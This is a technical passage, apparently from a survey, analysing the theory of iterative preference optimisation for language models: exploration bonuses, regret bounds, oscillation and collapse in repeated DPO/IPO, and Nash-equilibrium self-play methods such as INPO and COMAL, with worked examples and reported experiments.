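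Both policies are idealised. The proof assumes an oracle that returns the exact maximiser for the main policy, which DPO or reinforcement learning can only approximate. The learner could sample from the main policy by drawing from π_0 and rejecting most of the draws, but at β = 0.1, if typical draws score 1 below the best, it would keep only about one in 22,000. The paper suggests using a series of policies with gradually falling KL weights, so that each step keeps at least 37% of the previous policy's outputs.

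The enhancer is the larger problem, because a neural network's uncertainty has no closed-form expression. Developers instead use a checkpoint from another stage of training, a different sampling temperature, or the best of n outputs according to a reward model. The best of eight stays within a KL divergence of 1.2 from the main policy, but the theorem does not cover this method, because the output with the highest predicted reward may not be one whose reward is uncertain.

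### XPO

Exploratory preference optimization, or XPO, puts the bonus into the DPO loss and needs no separate estimate of uncertainty. In each round, annotators compare one output of the current policy with one output of π_0. The learner then minimises

α·Σ_i log π(y_i⁰) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far),

where y_i⁰ is the output of π_0 in round i and α > 0 sets the strength of exploration. The first term rewards policies that give these familiar outputs less probability.

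This amounts to optimism because of the formula for the target policy, which implies that

r(y) − β·log(π⋆(y)/π_0(y)) = β·log Z

for every output y. The right-hand side is the highest attainable value of the penalised objective. If a candidate policy takes the place of π⋆, then lowering its probability for a familiar output, whose score is known, raises the implied estimate of that value. The candidate is then the right one only if something better exists elsewhere.

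In the two-output example, the only candidates are π_0 and the target. If both outputs in the first round are poor, the two candidates have the same DPO loss. Any positive α breaks the tie in favour of the target, which gives the poor output a probability of about one in a billion. The next round then almost certainly compares the good output with the poor one. With many unfamiliar outputs, the bonus would not indicate which one to try first.

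The general guarantee therefore depends on a quantity called coverability. For one prompt, it equals the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability that any candidate policy gives to that output. It is just under 2 in the example, where the ratio between the target and π_0 reaches 1,000. Coverability is small when the candidates concentrate on the same outputs, and it can be as large as the number of outputs if there is a specialised candidate for each. After T rounds, the best policy so far falls short of the maximum by at most the order of

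(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(coverability·log|Π| / T),

up to logarithms. R is the range of the scores, V bounds the size of β·log(π/π_0), and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. No factor grows exponentially in 1/β, so at small β XPO needs far fewer rounds than online DPO in the worst case. The factor e^(2R) comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. It is 7.4 at R = 1 and 22,000 at R = 5, and the required number of comparisons grows with its square.

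Adding the bonus to a language model's training code takes about one line. But the theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum, and the bonus makes the loss non-convex even for linear policies, at least when β is small. Foster and colleagues also prove that, if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm that explores only with linear policies can be efficient in both labels and computing time. This includes any algorithm that minimises a modified DPO loss over linear policies. The hypothesis implies that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The lower bound on draws does not depend on it.

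Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model over three rounds, with a preference model as the annotator. The final length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the same loop without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the figures were 27.2 and 24.9. They caution that repeated runs can differ by three or four points, so these gains may be noise. They also drew both outputs from the current policy, although they warn that this can prevent exploration at small β, and they set α to zero in the last round.

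### Regret and the cautious learner

The guarantees for XPO and the enhancer concern the best policy of the whole run. A stricter measure is regret summed over rounds,

Regret(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ( J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ),

where J is the objective and π⋆ its maximiser. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, so a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) proves regret of this order for a method named PbPO. An enhancer again produces outputs unfamiliar relative to those of the previous policy, and annotators compare the two. The learner then keeps a confidence set of all reward models whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within a tolerance of the best fit. The next policy maximises the gain over the previous one under the least favourable reward model in the set.

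With two outputs, A and B, a tolerance of 1, and ten comparisons of which B wins six, the confidence set includes all score gaps from −0.5 to 1.4 in favour of B. Since B could still be worse, the learner keeps the previous policy. If B wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the set narrows to gaps from 0.12 to 0.70, and the learner moves all probability to B. The rule guards against trusting a poorly supported reward model, but it is pessimistic, so the search for new outputs depends on the enhancer.

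For linear scores, the regret is at most of order κ·d·√T, up to logarithms, and Jia shows that no algorithm can improve on d·√T. The factor κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic curve, about 5 if score gaps stay below 1 and about 150 if they reach 5. If each of H tokens has its own score, the bound grows by a factor of H^(3/2), which is 1,000 for a response of 100 tokens. Regret here is measured in expected score without a KL penalty, so a learner with low regret can still lose all variety in its outputs. It also counts only the main policy's outputs, although the enhancer produces half of what annotators see.

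Jia notes that the max-min problem is generally intractable for neural networks. The practical version replaces the confidence set with a penalty for poor fit and alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward model. The regret theorem does not extend to this version.

### From √T to log T

With a KL penalty, regret can grow much more slowly. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner called KL-UCB that generates one output per round and receives a noisy numerical score. It fits a score r̂ by least squares, adds a bonus b proportional to its uncertainty and capped at 1, and generates the next output from

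π_{t+1} ∝ π_0·exp((r̂ + b)/β).

The learner's regret on the penalised objective is at most of order (1/β)·D·log(N·T), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D is the eluder dimension, which measures how much squared uncertainty a learner can encounter over T rounds. The bound holds without a coverage condition.

The improvement arises because the policy changes smoothly with the scores and the penalised objective is flat at its maximum, so the loss shrinks faster than the estimation error. Suppose two outputs have equal probability under π_0, β = 1 and the true score gap is 1. A learner that estimates the gap at 1.2 loses 0.0037 on the penalised objective, and one that estimates it at 1.1 loses 0.00095, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Without the penalty, the learner always picks the output it rates highest, and a wrong pick can lower the objective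 by as much as the error in the estimated gap.

Regret is therefore a sum of squared errors instead of errors. If the error in round t is 1/√t, the errors over 10,000 rounds add up to about 199, but their squares add up to about 9.8. Earlier proofs dropped the KL terms before this step, so they got regret bounds that grow as √T. The new proof also uses optimism. The bonus keeps the estimated scores above the true ones, so the loss can be bounded by errors on outputs that the current policy generates, which are the outputs it learns about.

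The new bound grows more slowly, but it is smaller than the older one only in long runs. For linear scores, D and log N both grow like d·log T, so the new bound is closer to d²·(log T)²/β, while the older analysis gives about d·√T·log T. Ignoring constants, with ten features and β = 0.1, the new bound becomes smaller only after about two million rounds.

KL-UCB also cannot be run on a language model as written, because its bonus requires a search over all reward functions that fit the data and it relies on an idealised planner to supply the new policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues expect the result to carry over to comparisons but do not prove it.

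### Greedy sampling

A greedy learner fits the scores and samples from the resulting policy without an exploration bonus. This is much closer to what developers do, since DPO can approximate both steps. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that this approach can be efficient under both Bradley–Terry and general preferences, with online or offline data. Its bounds contain factors of exp(1/β).

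A short calculation shows how such a factor can replace a bonus. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, every greedy policy has the form π_0·exp(f/β)/Z with f between 0 and 1. The target's probability for any output is then at most e^(2/β) times the greedy policy's, so the penalty makes the learner keep sampling everything the target would produce, even when its estimates are wrong. At β = 1, the ratio is at most 7.4 and the model's own randomness provides enough exploration, but at β = 0.1 the ratio can reach 485 million.

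Online DPO's failure in the two-output example is compatible with this result. The 500 wasted rounds there, each with a shortfall of 0.37, add about 190 to the regret. That amount does not depend on T, so a bound that grows slowly in T can include it in a constant that is exponential in 1/β. If the range of the scores is smaller than β, the constant has little effect, and Foster and colleagues note that online DPO then needs no deliberate exploration.

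The bound for KL-UCB has no such exponential constant, but it counts only the scores that the learner receives. It assumes an idealised planner that can sample from π_0·exp((r̂ + b)/β), and it leaves out the draws from π_0 that this sampling requires, which may be very numerous. The bound is therefore consistent with the minimum number of draws that Foster and colleagues prove.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether its factors of exp(η) are necessary. Xie and colleagues' example shows that some exponential dependence on 1/β is unavoidable for a learner that starts at π_0 and draws both outputs from its current policy. The size of that dependence is far from settled, since at β = 0.05, exp(η) is about 485 million and the lower bound is six rounds.

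## When the loop oscillates or loses its variety

Most of the guarantees for limited data assume that every output has a score and that the reference stays fixed. If the reference instead follows the current model and preferences can be cyclic, the loop can oscillate forever or produce a model that puts nearly all its probability on one output, even with unlimited comparisons and exact training. Chen and colleagues treat repeated IPO as a dynamical system, a fixed rule that turns each round's policy into the next, and work out when each outcome occurs.

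### The update and its three settings

The rule has three settings. α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the reference follows the current model. λ is the share of compared outputs that come from the current model, and the rest come from a fixed distribution μ_0, such as an older model or dataset. η = 1/β is the update strength. In round t, annotators therefore compare outputs drawn from

μ_t = λ·π_t + (1 − λ)·μ_0,

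and exact IPO produces the next policy

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(η·P(y ≻ μ_t)).

The first two factors together form the reference, a geometric mixture of the current policy and a fixed one. The third factor raises the probability of outputs that often win against μ_t. At α = 0 the reference is always the fixed policy, and at α = 1 each model is the reference for the next.

If α is below 1, a policy that the update leaves unchanged must satisfy

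π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( (η/(1 − α))·P(y ≻ μ) ).

At such a resting point, as under exact DPO, α = 0.9 has the same effect as a fixed reference with ten times the update strength. This equivalence does not establish whether the loop reaches that point.

### Cyclic preferences

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a, and both π_ref and μ_0 are evenly split. The even split is then a resting point, because every output wins half its comparisons. To test whether the loop returns to it after a small disturbance, let d_A, d_B and d_C be the deviations of the three probabilities from 1/3. A's win rate rises when B becomes more common and falls when C does, so to first order

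d_A′ = α·d_A + (ηλa/3)·(d_B − d_C),

and likewise for B and C. The three differences (d_B − d_C, d_C − d_A, d_A − d_B) form a vector at right angles to the original deviation and √3 times as long. By Pythagoras, one round multiplies the size of the deviation by √(α² + a²η²λ²/3). The even split is therefore unstable if

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

With a = 0.3 and λ = 1, the loop becomes unstable near η = 5.8 when α = 0 and near η = 2.5 when α = 0.9. At α = 0.9 and η = 4, a small deviation grows by 14% per round and makes a full turn in just under ten rounds, so a different output takes the lead about every three rounds.

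This calculation covers only policies close to the even split, but in this example the even split is the loop's only resting point. At any resting point, log π(y) equals a constant plus a multiple of y's win rate against π. The average of that win rate over π is 1/2, since any policy wins half its comparisons with itself. Its average over the three outputs, weighted equally, is also 1/2, because each output's win and loss cancel. So log π must have the same average under both weightings, which is possible only if all three probabilities are equal.

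Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop converges from every start, whatever the preferences, if

α + ηλ‖A‖/2 < 1.

Here A is the matrix of win probabilities minus 1/2, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The proof compares two copies of the loop that start from different policies. Each round, a share α of the difference between their log-probabilities carries over through the reference. The difference also changes the mix of sampled opponents, which adds at most ηλ‖A‖/2 times the size of the difference. If α + ηλ‖A‖/2 < 1, the copies converge to the same policy.

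In the three-output cycle, ‖A‖ is √3·a, or 0.52 for a = 0.3, which gives the following thresholds at λ = 1:

| α | IPO: convergence proved for η below | IPO: even split unstable for η above | DPO: even split unstable for η above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | never | 0 | 0 |

Between the first two thresholds, small deviations die out, but neither theorem covers starts far from the even split.

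The convergence condition also restricts η when preferences contain no cycles. ‖A‖, which Chen and colleagues describe as the part of the preferences that can cause cycling, is 1/2 even when there are two outputs and one always wins, so the condition requires η < 4(1 − α)/λ. With two outputs, the loop actually converges for every η as long as α is below 1, because if their win probabilities are p and 1 − p, their win rates always differ by p − 1/2, whichever opponents annotators see. ‖A‖ can also grow in proportion to the number of outputs. For 1,000 outputs, a fixed reference and on-policy data, the version of the condition that assumes nothing about the preferences requires η < 0.004.

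DPO starts to oscillate at a quarter of IPO's update strength because it turns win rates into scores, and near even odds a small change in win rate changes the score by four times as much. DPO's convergence theorem requires some fixed opponents and is much weaker. For the same cycle with α = 0, λ = 1/2 and an even μ_0, it does not guarantee convergence for any η above 0.014, while instability begins near 2.9. Under exact Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO cannot oscillate, because its solution does not depend on which outputs annotators compare. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for no other preferences.

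They advise developers to keep α, η and λ small. For α, this is right if η stays the same. But a larger α also moves the resting point, so a fairer comparison holds η/(1 − α) constant. In the cycle with a = 0.3 and λ = 1, the loop then becomes unstable when this ratio exceeds 5.8 at α = 0, or 25 at α = 0.9. A slower-moving reference therefore damps the oscillation if the update is weakened in proportion.

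The number of rounds matters too. At α = 1 and η = 1, the even split is unstable, but a deviation grows by only 1.5% per round, or about 8% over five rounds, which few developers would notice. Algorithms built to converge even when preferences are cyclic matter most for long loops with strong updates.

### Ranked preferences

Without cycles, the danger is a loss of variety. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the outputs have an order in which a higher output does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property. For two neighbours y and y′ in the ranking, with y the better one, the update gives

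log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_{t+1}(y′)) = α·log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′)) + (1 − α)·log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) + η·(P(y ≻ μ_t) − P(y′ ≻ μ_t)).

At α = 1, the old log-odds carry over in full and the last term adds to them each round. If neighbours differ against at least one opponent and some opponents come from a μ_0 that includes every output, each addition is at least a fixed amount. The best output's probability therefore tends to 1, and the entropy, −Σ π(y)·log π(y), which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, tends to zero.

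The theorem guarantees a steady fall in entropy only from some round onwards, and entropy can rise at first. In the running three-output example, under IPO with α = 1, λ = 1 and η = 1, entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.09 over four rounds as the probabilities even out, then drops below its starting value in the ninth. The best output reaches 98% after 23 rounds, compared with five for DPO. IPO is slower because a score lead of 1 adds only about 0.2 to the log-odds in each round, whereas under DPO it adds 1.

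If α is below 1, old contributions fade and the log-odds stay bounded, so no output disappears completely. The policy can still become very concentrated. In the same example, with the starting policy as the fixed part of the reference, the loop settles at 0.27, 0.37 and 0.35 for α = 0.8, but the best output gets 97% for α = 0.95. Chen and colleagues prove that after enough rounds the best output has a probability of at least

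1 − 1/( exp(ηλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1 ).

δ is the smallest difference in win rate against μ_0 between any two neighbours, multiplied by 1 − λ.

This bound is loose. With the same three scores, a uniform reference, a uniform μ_0 and λ = 1/2, it guarantees that the best output gets 90% of the probability only when η/(1 − α) exceeds 94, but the loop reaches 90% at about 11. At λ = 1 the constant δ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, although concentration still occurs. With two outputs, the limit is the same for every λ, because their win rates always differ by p − 1/2.

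The bound also omits the reference, which can make it false. Suppose one of two outputs always wins, but π_ref gives it a probability of one in 22,000. With η/(1 − α) = 20 and λ = 1/2, its probability should be at least about 60% under the bound, but the loop settles at 50%. The theorem for DPO avoids this problem by including a term for the reference.

The factor λ in the exponent is also misleading, because it makes on-policy sampling look like a main cause of collapse. It comes from a proof step that multiplies the win-rate difference by λ, which the update itself does not do. On-policy sampling can widen the gaps between good outputs by making strong opponents more common, but the simulations show no overall increase in collapse from it.

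### The HelpSteer simulations

Chen and colleagues ran the update on preferences derived from NVIDIA's public HelpSteer dataset, which contains 35,331 responses with separate human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They picked four responses for each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they chose one of the five attributes at random and set the win probability to σ(difference in scores on that attribute). Cycles arise because different pairs can follow different attributes.

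This produced 118 cyclic sets and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Chen and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds on each, starting from an even split. Larger values of α or η increased the swings in probability on the cyclic sets, on average, and drove the final entropy towards zero on the transitive ones. A larger λ also increased the swings on the cyclic sets but slightly raised the final entropy on the transitive ones. DPO behaved similarly, except that α had little effect on the size of its swings.

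The simulations confirm that the theory describes more than one hand-picked cycle, but they are little evidence of how often annotators' preferences are cyclic. Nobody compared the responses directly. The cycles came from choosing attributes at random, and even then only 1.6% of the sets were cyclic. The policy was a set of four probabilities rather than a language model, and it was trained for 3,000 rounds, far more than any training pipeline runs. At α = 0.9, five rounds remove only 41% of the starting policy's influence on the log-odds.

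Chen and colleagues left out the remaining 2,455 sets, about a third, which have no cycle but are not strongly transitive. In such sets, the choice of opponents can determine the winner. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. At α = 1 and λ = 1, B gains at first by beating C, but once C is rare, A slowly takes over. If 10% of the opponents instead come from an even μ_0, C never disappears from the comparisons and B wins permanently. Fixed opponents reduce oscillation, but they can make the loop reward success against outputs the model has stopped producing.

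*TPMM-DPO* attributes oscillating performance to noise that each round passes to the next through a moving reference, a cause that does not require cycles. In the exact update with α = 1, independent errors in the log-odds accumulate in proportion to √T, while a constant real lead grows in proportion to T. Such noise can decide between nearly equal outputs but should only delay a clearly better one. The simulations do not test this, because their noisy versions estimate each win probability once, from five comparisons, and reuse that estimate for the whole run.

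### Continuing or restarting a language model

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compare a moving reference with a fixed one on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They gave the model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated rounds of DPO. The preferred answers always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, to imitate users who favour whatever is newest. The trait often grew until it was extreme when each round continued from the previous model and used it as the reference, but it mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. The exception was restarted runs with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per round, in which the trait grew until the second round and then stopped.

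The result matches the direction the theory predicts, but exact training would not produce it. When preferred answers come from π_t and rejected ones from the original model π_0, the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with score log(π_t/π_0). An exact round would multiply this log-ratio by 1 + η if training continues from the previous model, and by η if it restarts. At β = 0.1, one of the values that Roe and colleagues used, the factors are 11 and 10, so the trait should grow rapidly either way. The restarted runs probably stayed stable because each round trained only briefly on a small dataset, so restarting might not keep the trait stable if a developer trains longer.

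In the continued runs, the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, a measure of variety, rose at first along with the trait, but fell in the runs where answers became incoherent. In one run that Roe and colleagues examined closely, an automatic judge still rated the answers as fairly coherent, although average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth round. A developer who tracked only entropy or only the judge's ratings could miss the change.

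### Anchoring the reference or mixing in data

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) treats real data, tool use and human feedback as instances of an "entropy reservoir", an outside source of variety. It proves that self-training collapses without a reservoir and gives conditions under which a reservoir keeps training stable. This grouping is too coarse for preference loops, because choosing among a model's own outputs is what removes the variety, and the two usual anchors, a partly fixed reference and real training data, protect it to very different degrees.

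With a partly fixed reference, win rates lie between 0 and 1 and their accumulated weight is at most η/(1 − α). If repeated IPO starts from π_ref, every output therefore keeps a probability of at least

π_ref(y)·exp(−η/(1 − α)).

The weakness of this anchor seems to come from the accumulated preferences, which can overwhelm the reference. Chen and colleagues instead say that successive rounds dilute any fixed source, but the reference keeps its full weight in the formula for the resting point.

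The loop of Ferbach and colleagues, by contrast, adds reference data to the curated data. If the curated share is s, each output y keeps a probability of at least (1 − s)·π_ref(y), however strong the preferences are. The following table compares the two anchors when the reference gives two outputs equal probability and the better one wins 73% of comparisons. It shows the worse output's probability, as the limit under IPO with a partly fixed reference and as the guaranteed minimum with mixed data.

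| α or s | Partly fixed reference, η = 1 | Partly fixed reference, η = 10 | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.005 |

The partly fixed reference preserves plenty of variety when updates are weak and α is small. It fails to do so when η is large or α is close to 1, because an output's probability can then be so small (e.g. 10⁻¹⁰) that it is effectively zero.

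Fixed opponents (λ < 1) do not provide the same protection as mixed data, because the model is compared with them but does not learn to imitate them. An output from μ_0 that keeps losing still becomes rare. To get the additive minimum in a DPO loop, a developer would have to add ordinary training on reference data. Roe and colleagues suggest testing something similar, alternating DPO with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset, because the KL penalty may not stop a slow drift in behaviour.

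The minimum protects bad outputs as well as good ones. In the three-output example, the worst output starts at 60%. If half of every training set comes from that starting distribution, the worst output can never fall below 30%, whatever people prefer. Curating the reference data would lower this figure, but someone would have to decide in advance which outputs to protect.

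## Proofs for preferences that no single score can express

Anchoring a loop keeps it from losing variety but does not determine which policy it should reach when preferences form a cycle. Such cycles can arise even if every individual rater is consistent. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups that both follow the Bradley–Terry model. One group, 60% of raters, gives outputs A, B and C the scores 1, 2 and 3. The other 40% give them 5, 3 and 1. Across all raters, A beats B in 51.4% of comparisons, B beats C in 51.4%, and C beats A in 53.6%. No single score per output can reproduce this cycle, so theorists use a target from game theory.

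### The preference game and its Nash policy

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat alignment as a game between two policies, π and π′. The payoff to π is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that a rater prefers an output of π to an output of π′. A Nash policy solves

max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

With finitely many outputs, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that neither player gains by choosing last. The two players have the same options and their win rates add up to 1, so the value of the game is 1/2. A Nash policy therefore wins at least 50% of its comparisons against any other policy. If one output beats all others, the Nash policy always produces it.

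Liu and colleagues use a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. Let the Nash policy have probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates against the three outputs, minus 1/2, are

- against A: 0.4b − 0.3c
- against B: 0.4c − 0.4a
- against C: 0.3a − 0.4b.

None of these may be negative. Their average, weighted by a, b and c, is zero, so if the policy uses all three outputs, all three quantities must be zero. This gives a = c and b = 3a/4, so the probabilities are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. In any three-way cycle, each output's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. An even split would be exploitable, because C wins 53.3% of comparisons against it.

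The same rule gives B 57% of the probability in the two-group example. Randomising matters little there, since a model that always produced B would still win 48.6% of comparisons with its strongest opponent.

### Self-play by mirror descent

Because the game is symmetric, one model can play both sides. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single learner competing with its own current version does as well as two learners competing with each other. In their method, SPO, the model generates several outputs, a judge compares them in pairs, and each output's share of wins becomes its reward. A standard learning rule for such games is mirror descent, here in the form also known as multiplicative weights:

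π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)).

This is exact IPO with on-policy data and each model as the reference for the next, the loop that oscillates under cyclic preferences.

The average of its policies, π̄, still approaches a Nash policy. Over T rounds, the log-probability of an output y rises by at least ηT·(P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2) − η²T/8, where the last term bounds the effect of normalisation. No probability can exceed 1, so

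P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/π_1(y))/(ηT) + η/8.

If η is proportional to 1/√T, the excess over 1/2 shrinks as 1/√T. When training starts from an even split among three outputs, the best η limits the excess to 0.074 after 100 rounds and 0.0074 after 10,000.

The individual policies behave differently. If a Nash policy π⋆ uses every output, it wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, and the update changes KL(π⋆‖π_t) by

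log E[exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t))] − η/2,

with y drawn from π_t. This is never negative, because the exponential function is convex and the average win rate of π_t against itself is 1/2. The latest model therefore circles the Nash policy at a distance that never shrinks. In the lopsided game with η = 0.3, small deviations grow by about 0.2% per round.

Deploying the average policy would mean keeping every model, although Swamy and colleagues point out that a convex policy class contains a single policy equivalent to that average. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not produce that policy, because a network's output distribution is not a linear function of its weights.

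Their theorem bounds the average policy's exploitability by 2·Reg(T)/T, where Reg(T) is the learner's regret and win rates are rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The main version assumes that the learner observes its exact loss in every round, and an appendix extends the theorem to single observed comparisons. Their experiments use simulated control tasks, not language models.

Two 2024 methods bring the same update to language models. SPPO, short for self-play preference optimization like SPO, fits log(π(y)/π_t(y)) to

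η·(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)

by least squares, where P̂ is a win rate estimated from sampled outputs. It thus replaces the exact normalising constant with an approximation that is accurate for small η. Direct Nash Optimization fits the policy's implied preferences to the observed ones with a cross-entropy loss. Liu and colleagues class both as versions of mirror descent, so only their average converges, and both need win-rate estimates, which can be expensive.

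### Adding a penalty to the game

One way to stop the circling is to charge both players for leaving a fixed reference. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref).

This game has exactly one Nash policy, π_β, which satisfies

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_β)/β).

The penalty weakens the 50% guarantee. Since π_β is the best reply to itself in the penalised game, an opponent π′ can win at most 1/2 + β·KL(π′‖π_ref) of its comparisons with π_β. An opponent close to the reference can therefore win little more than half, but a distant one could still win almost always under this bound. In the lopsided game with β = 0.1 and reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, π_β has probabilities of about 0.275, 0.280 and 0.445. Its strongest opponent always produces C and wins 52.9% of comparisons.

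Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, first blends the current policy with the reference,

ν_t ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ)·π_ref^(ηβ),

and then sets π_{t+1} ∝ ν_t·exp(η·P(y ≻ ν_t)). The opponents thus come from the blend, and the latest policy converges to π_β. Descriptions of its speed conflict. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call it sublinear, whereas Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call it linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. A short calculation reconciles them:

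KL(π_β‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ)·KL(π_β‖π_t) + η²/8.

With a fixed η, this bound falls geometrically, but only to a floor of η/(8β). Removing the floor requires reducing η over time, and the error then falls as 1/T.

Iterative Nash policy optimization, or INPO, draws opponents from the current policy instead:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ)·π_ref(y)^(ηβ)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)).

This is the repeated IPO update of the previous section with α = 1 − ηβ and λ = 1. Its practical advantage is a loss that uses individual choices and requires no estimated win rates:

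( log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ηβ·log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − (1 − ηβ)·log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)) − η/2 )².

Liu and colleagues prove that, if η ≤ β/(β² + 1/2), each exact round multiplies KL(π_β‖π_t) by at most 1 − ηβ/2. The latest policy therefore converges for any positive β if the steps are small enough, which the convergence condition in the previous section did not show. At β = 0.1, even the largest permitted step guarantees only about a 1% reduction in this divergence per round, so a tenfold reduction takes up to 235 rounds.

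*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a last-iterate convergence rate for mirror descent that improves as preferences become closer to additive. Preferences are additive when the difference between two outputs' win rates is the same against every opponent. The step size must be set according to how far the preferences are from additive, which a developer would first have to estimate.

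### Refreshing the reference

The developer can recover the original game's Nash policy by solving the penalised game, making its solution the new reference, and repeating. Wang and colleagues call the reference a magnet and the procedure magnetic preference optimization. Each step in solving the penalised game maximises the win rate minus two penalties, β·KL(π‖magnet) and (1/η)·KL(π‖π_k), where π_k is the current policy. The exact solution is INPO's update with η/(1 + ηβ) in place of η. For small enough η, each step divides the KL divergence from the penalised game's Nash policy by at least 1 + ηβ.

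Wang and colleagues then prove that every exact refresh brings the magnet closer to the nearest Nash policy of the original game, and that the successive magnets converge to a Nash policy. Their linear convergence rate applies only to the steps between refreshes, not to the convergence of the magnets.

COMAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, has the same two levels. An exact stage finds the policy that solves

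π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/β).

Mirror descent with η = 1/β differs only in the opponent, which is the old policy π_t instead of the new one. That change reverses the outcome. For any Nash policy π⋆ of the original game,

KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π⋆‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t).

In the previous section's symmetric cycle, with a = 0.3 and β = 0.1, one mirror-descent step doubles a small deviation from the Nash policy, while one exact COMAL stage halves it. Nobody can sample from a policy before training it, so COMAL runs several rounds of INPO to find each stage's policy.

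The convergence theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every output the starting model can produce. This is a strong assumption for text, though Liu and colleagues call it mild, because each of these outputs, including gibberish, would have to win exactly half its comparisons with that policy. Bradley–Terry preferences with a single best output violate it. The assumption is probably stronger than necessary, since COMAL still converges in that case because each stage raises the best output's odds against all others.

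Liu and colleagues also allow each stage to be solved inexactly, provided that the KL error in stage t is at most a constant divided by t⁴. For the lopsided game, that constant is about 10⁻²⁴ under their definitions. Enough exact inner steps could reach this accuracy, but no realistic number of sampled comparisons could, so the theorem covers stopping the optimisation early but not noisy preferences. Wang and colleagues also report an extension to approximate solutions.

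Wang and colleagues analyse one version of magnetic preference optimization but train another. To save memory, the trained version draws opponents from the magnet and replaces opponent and magnet together. Between replacements, exact steps only reweight the magnet's probabilities by a factor of exp(c·P(y ≻ magnet)), where c is at most 1/β. Each replacement therefore completes one step of plain mirror descent, whose latest policy is not guaranteed to converge.

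That may not matter over a few stages. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, for safety in three stages. Judged by GPT-4o, its answers beat the starting model's in 51.8%, 69.9% and 79.5% of cases after successive stages. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 30.1% of cases and tied in 54.2%. They conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent overfits to it.

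### COMAL's experiments

Liu and colleagues first ran the algorithms on the lopsided game, starting from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO cycled away from the Nash policy. INPO settled at a policy other than the Nash policy, as the theory predicts. COMAL, with β = 0.1, η = 0.3 and 200 stages of 25 inner steps, reduced the equilibrium gap to around 10⁻¹¹. This gap is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds 1/2.

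Twenty-five steps are far too few to solve a stage. By a linear calculation, an exact stage would shrink small deviations to 43% of their size, but a 25-step stage shrinks them only to about 88%. COMAL thus tolerates much larger optimisation errors here than its theorem allows.

For the language-model test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds on 10,000 prompts each. The model wrote five answers per prompt, and an automatic judge picked the best and the worst as a training pair. COMAL refreshed its reference every six rounds. The same judge then compared the finished models on separate prompts:

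| Opponent | COMAL's win rate, Llama-3-8B (%) | COMAL's win rate, Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| DPO, one pass | 78.6 | 79.5 |
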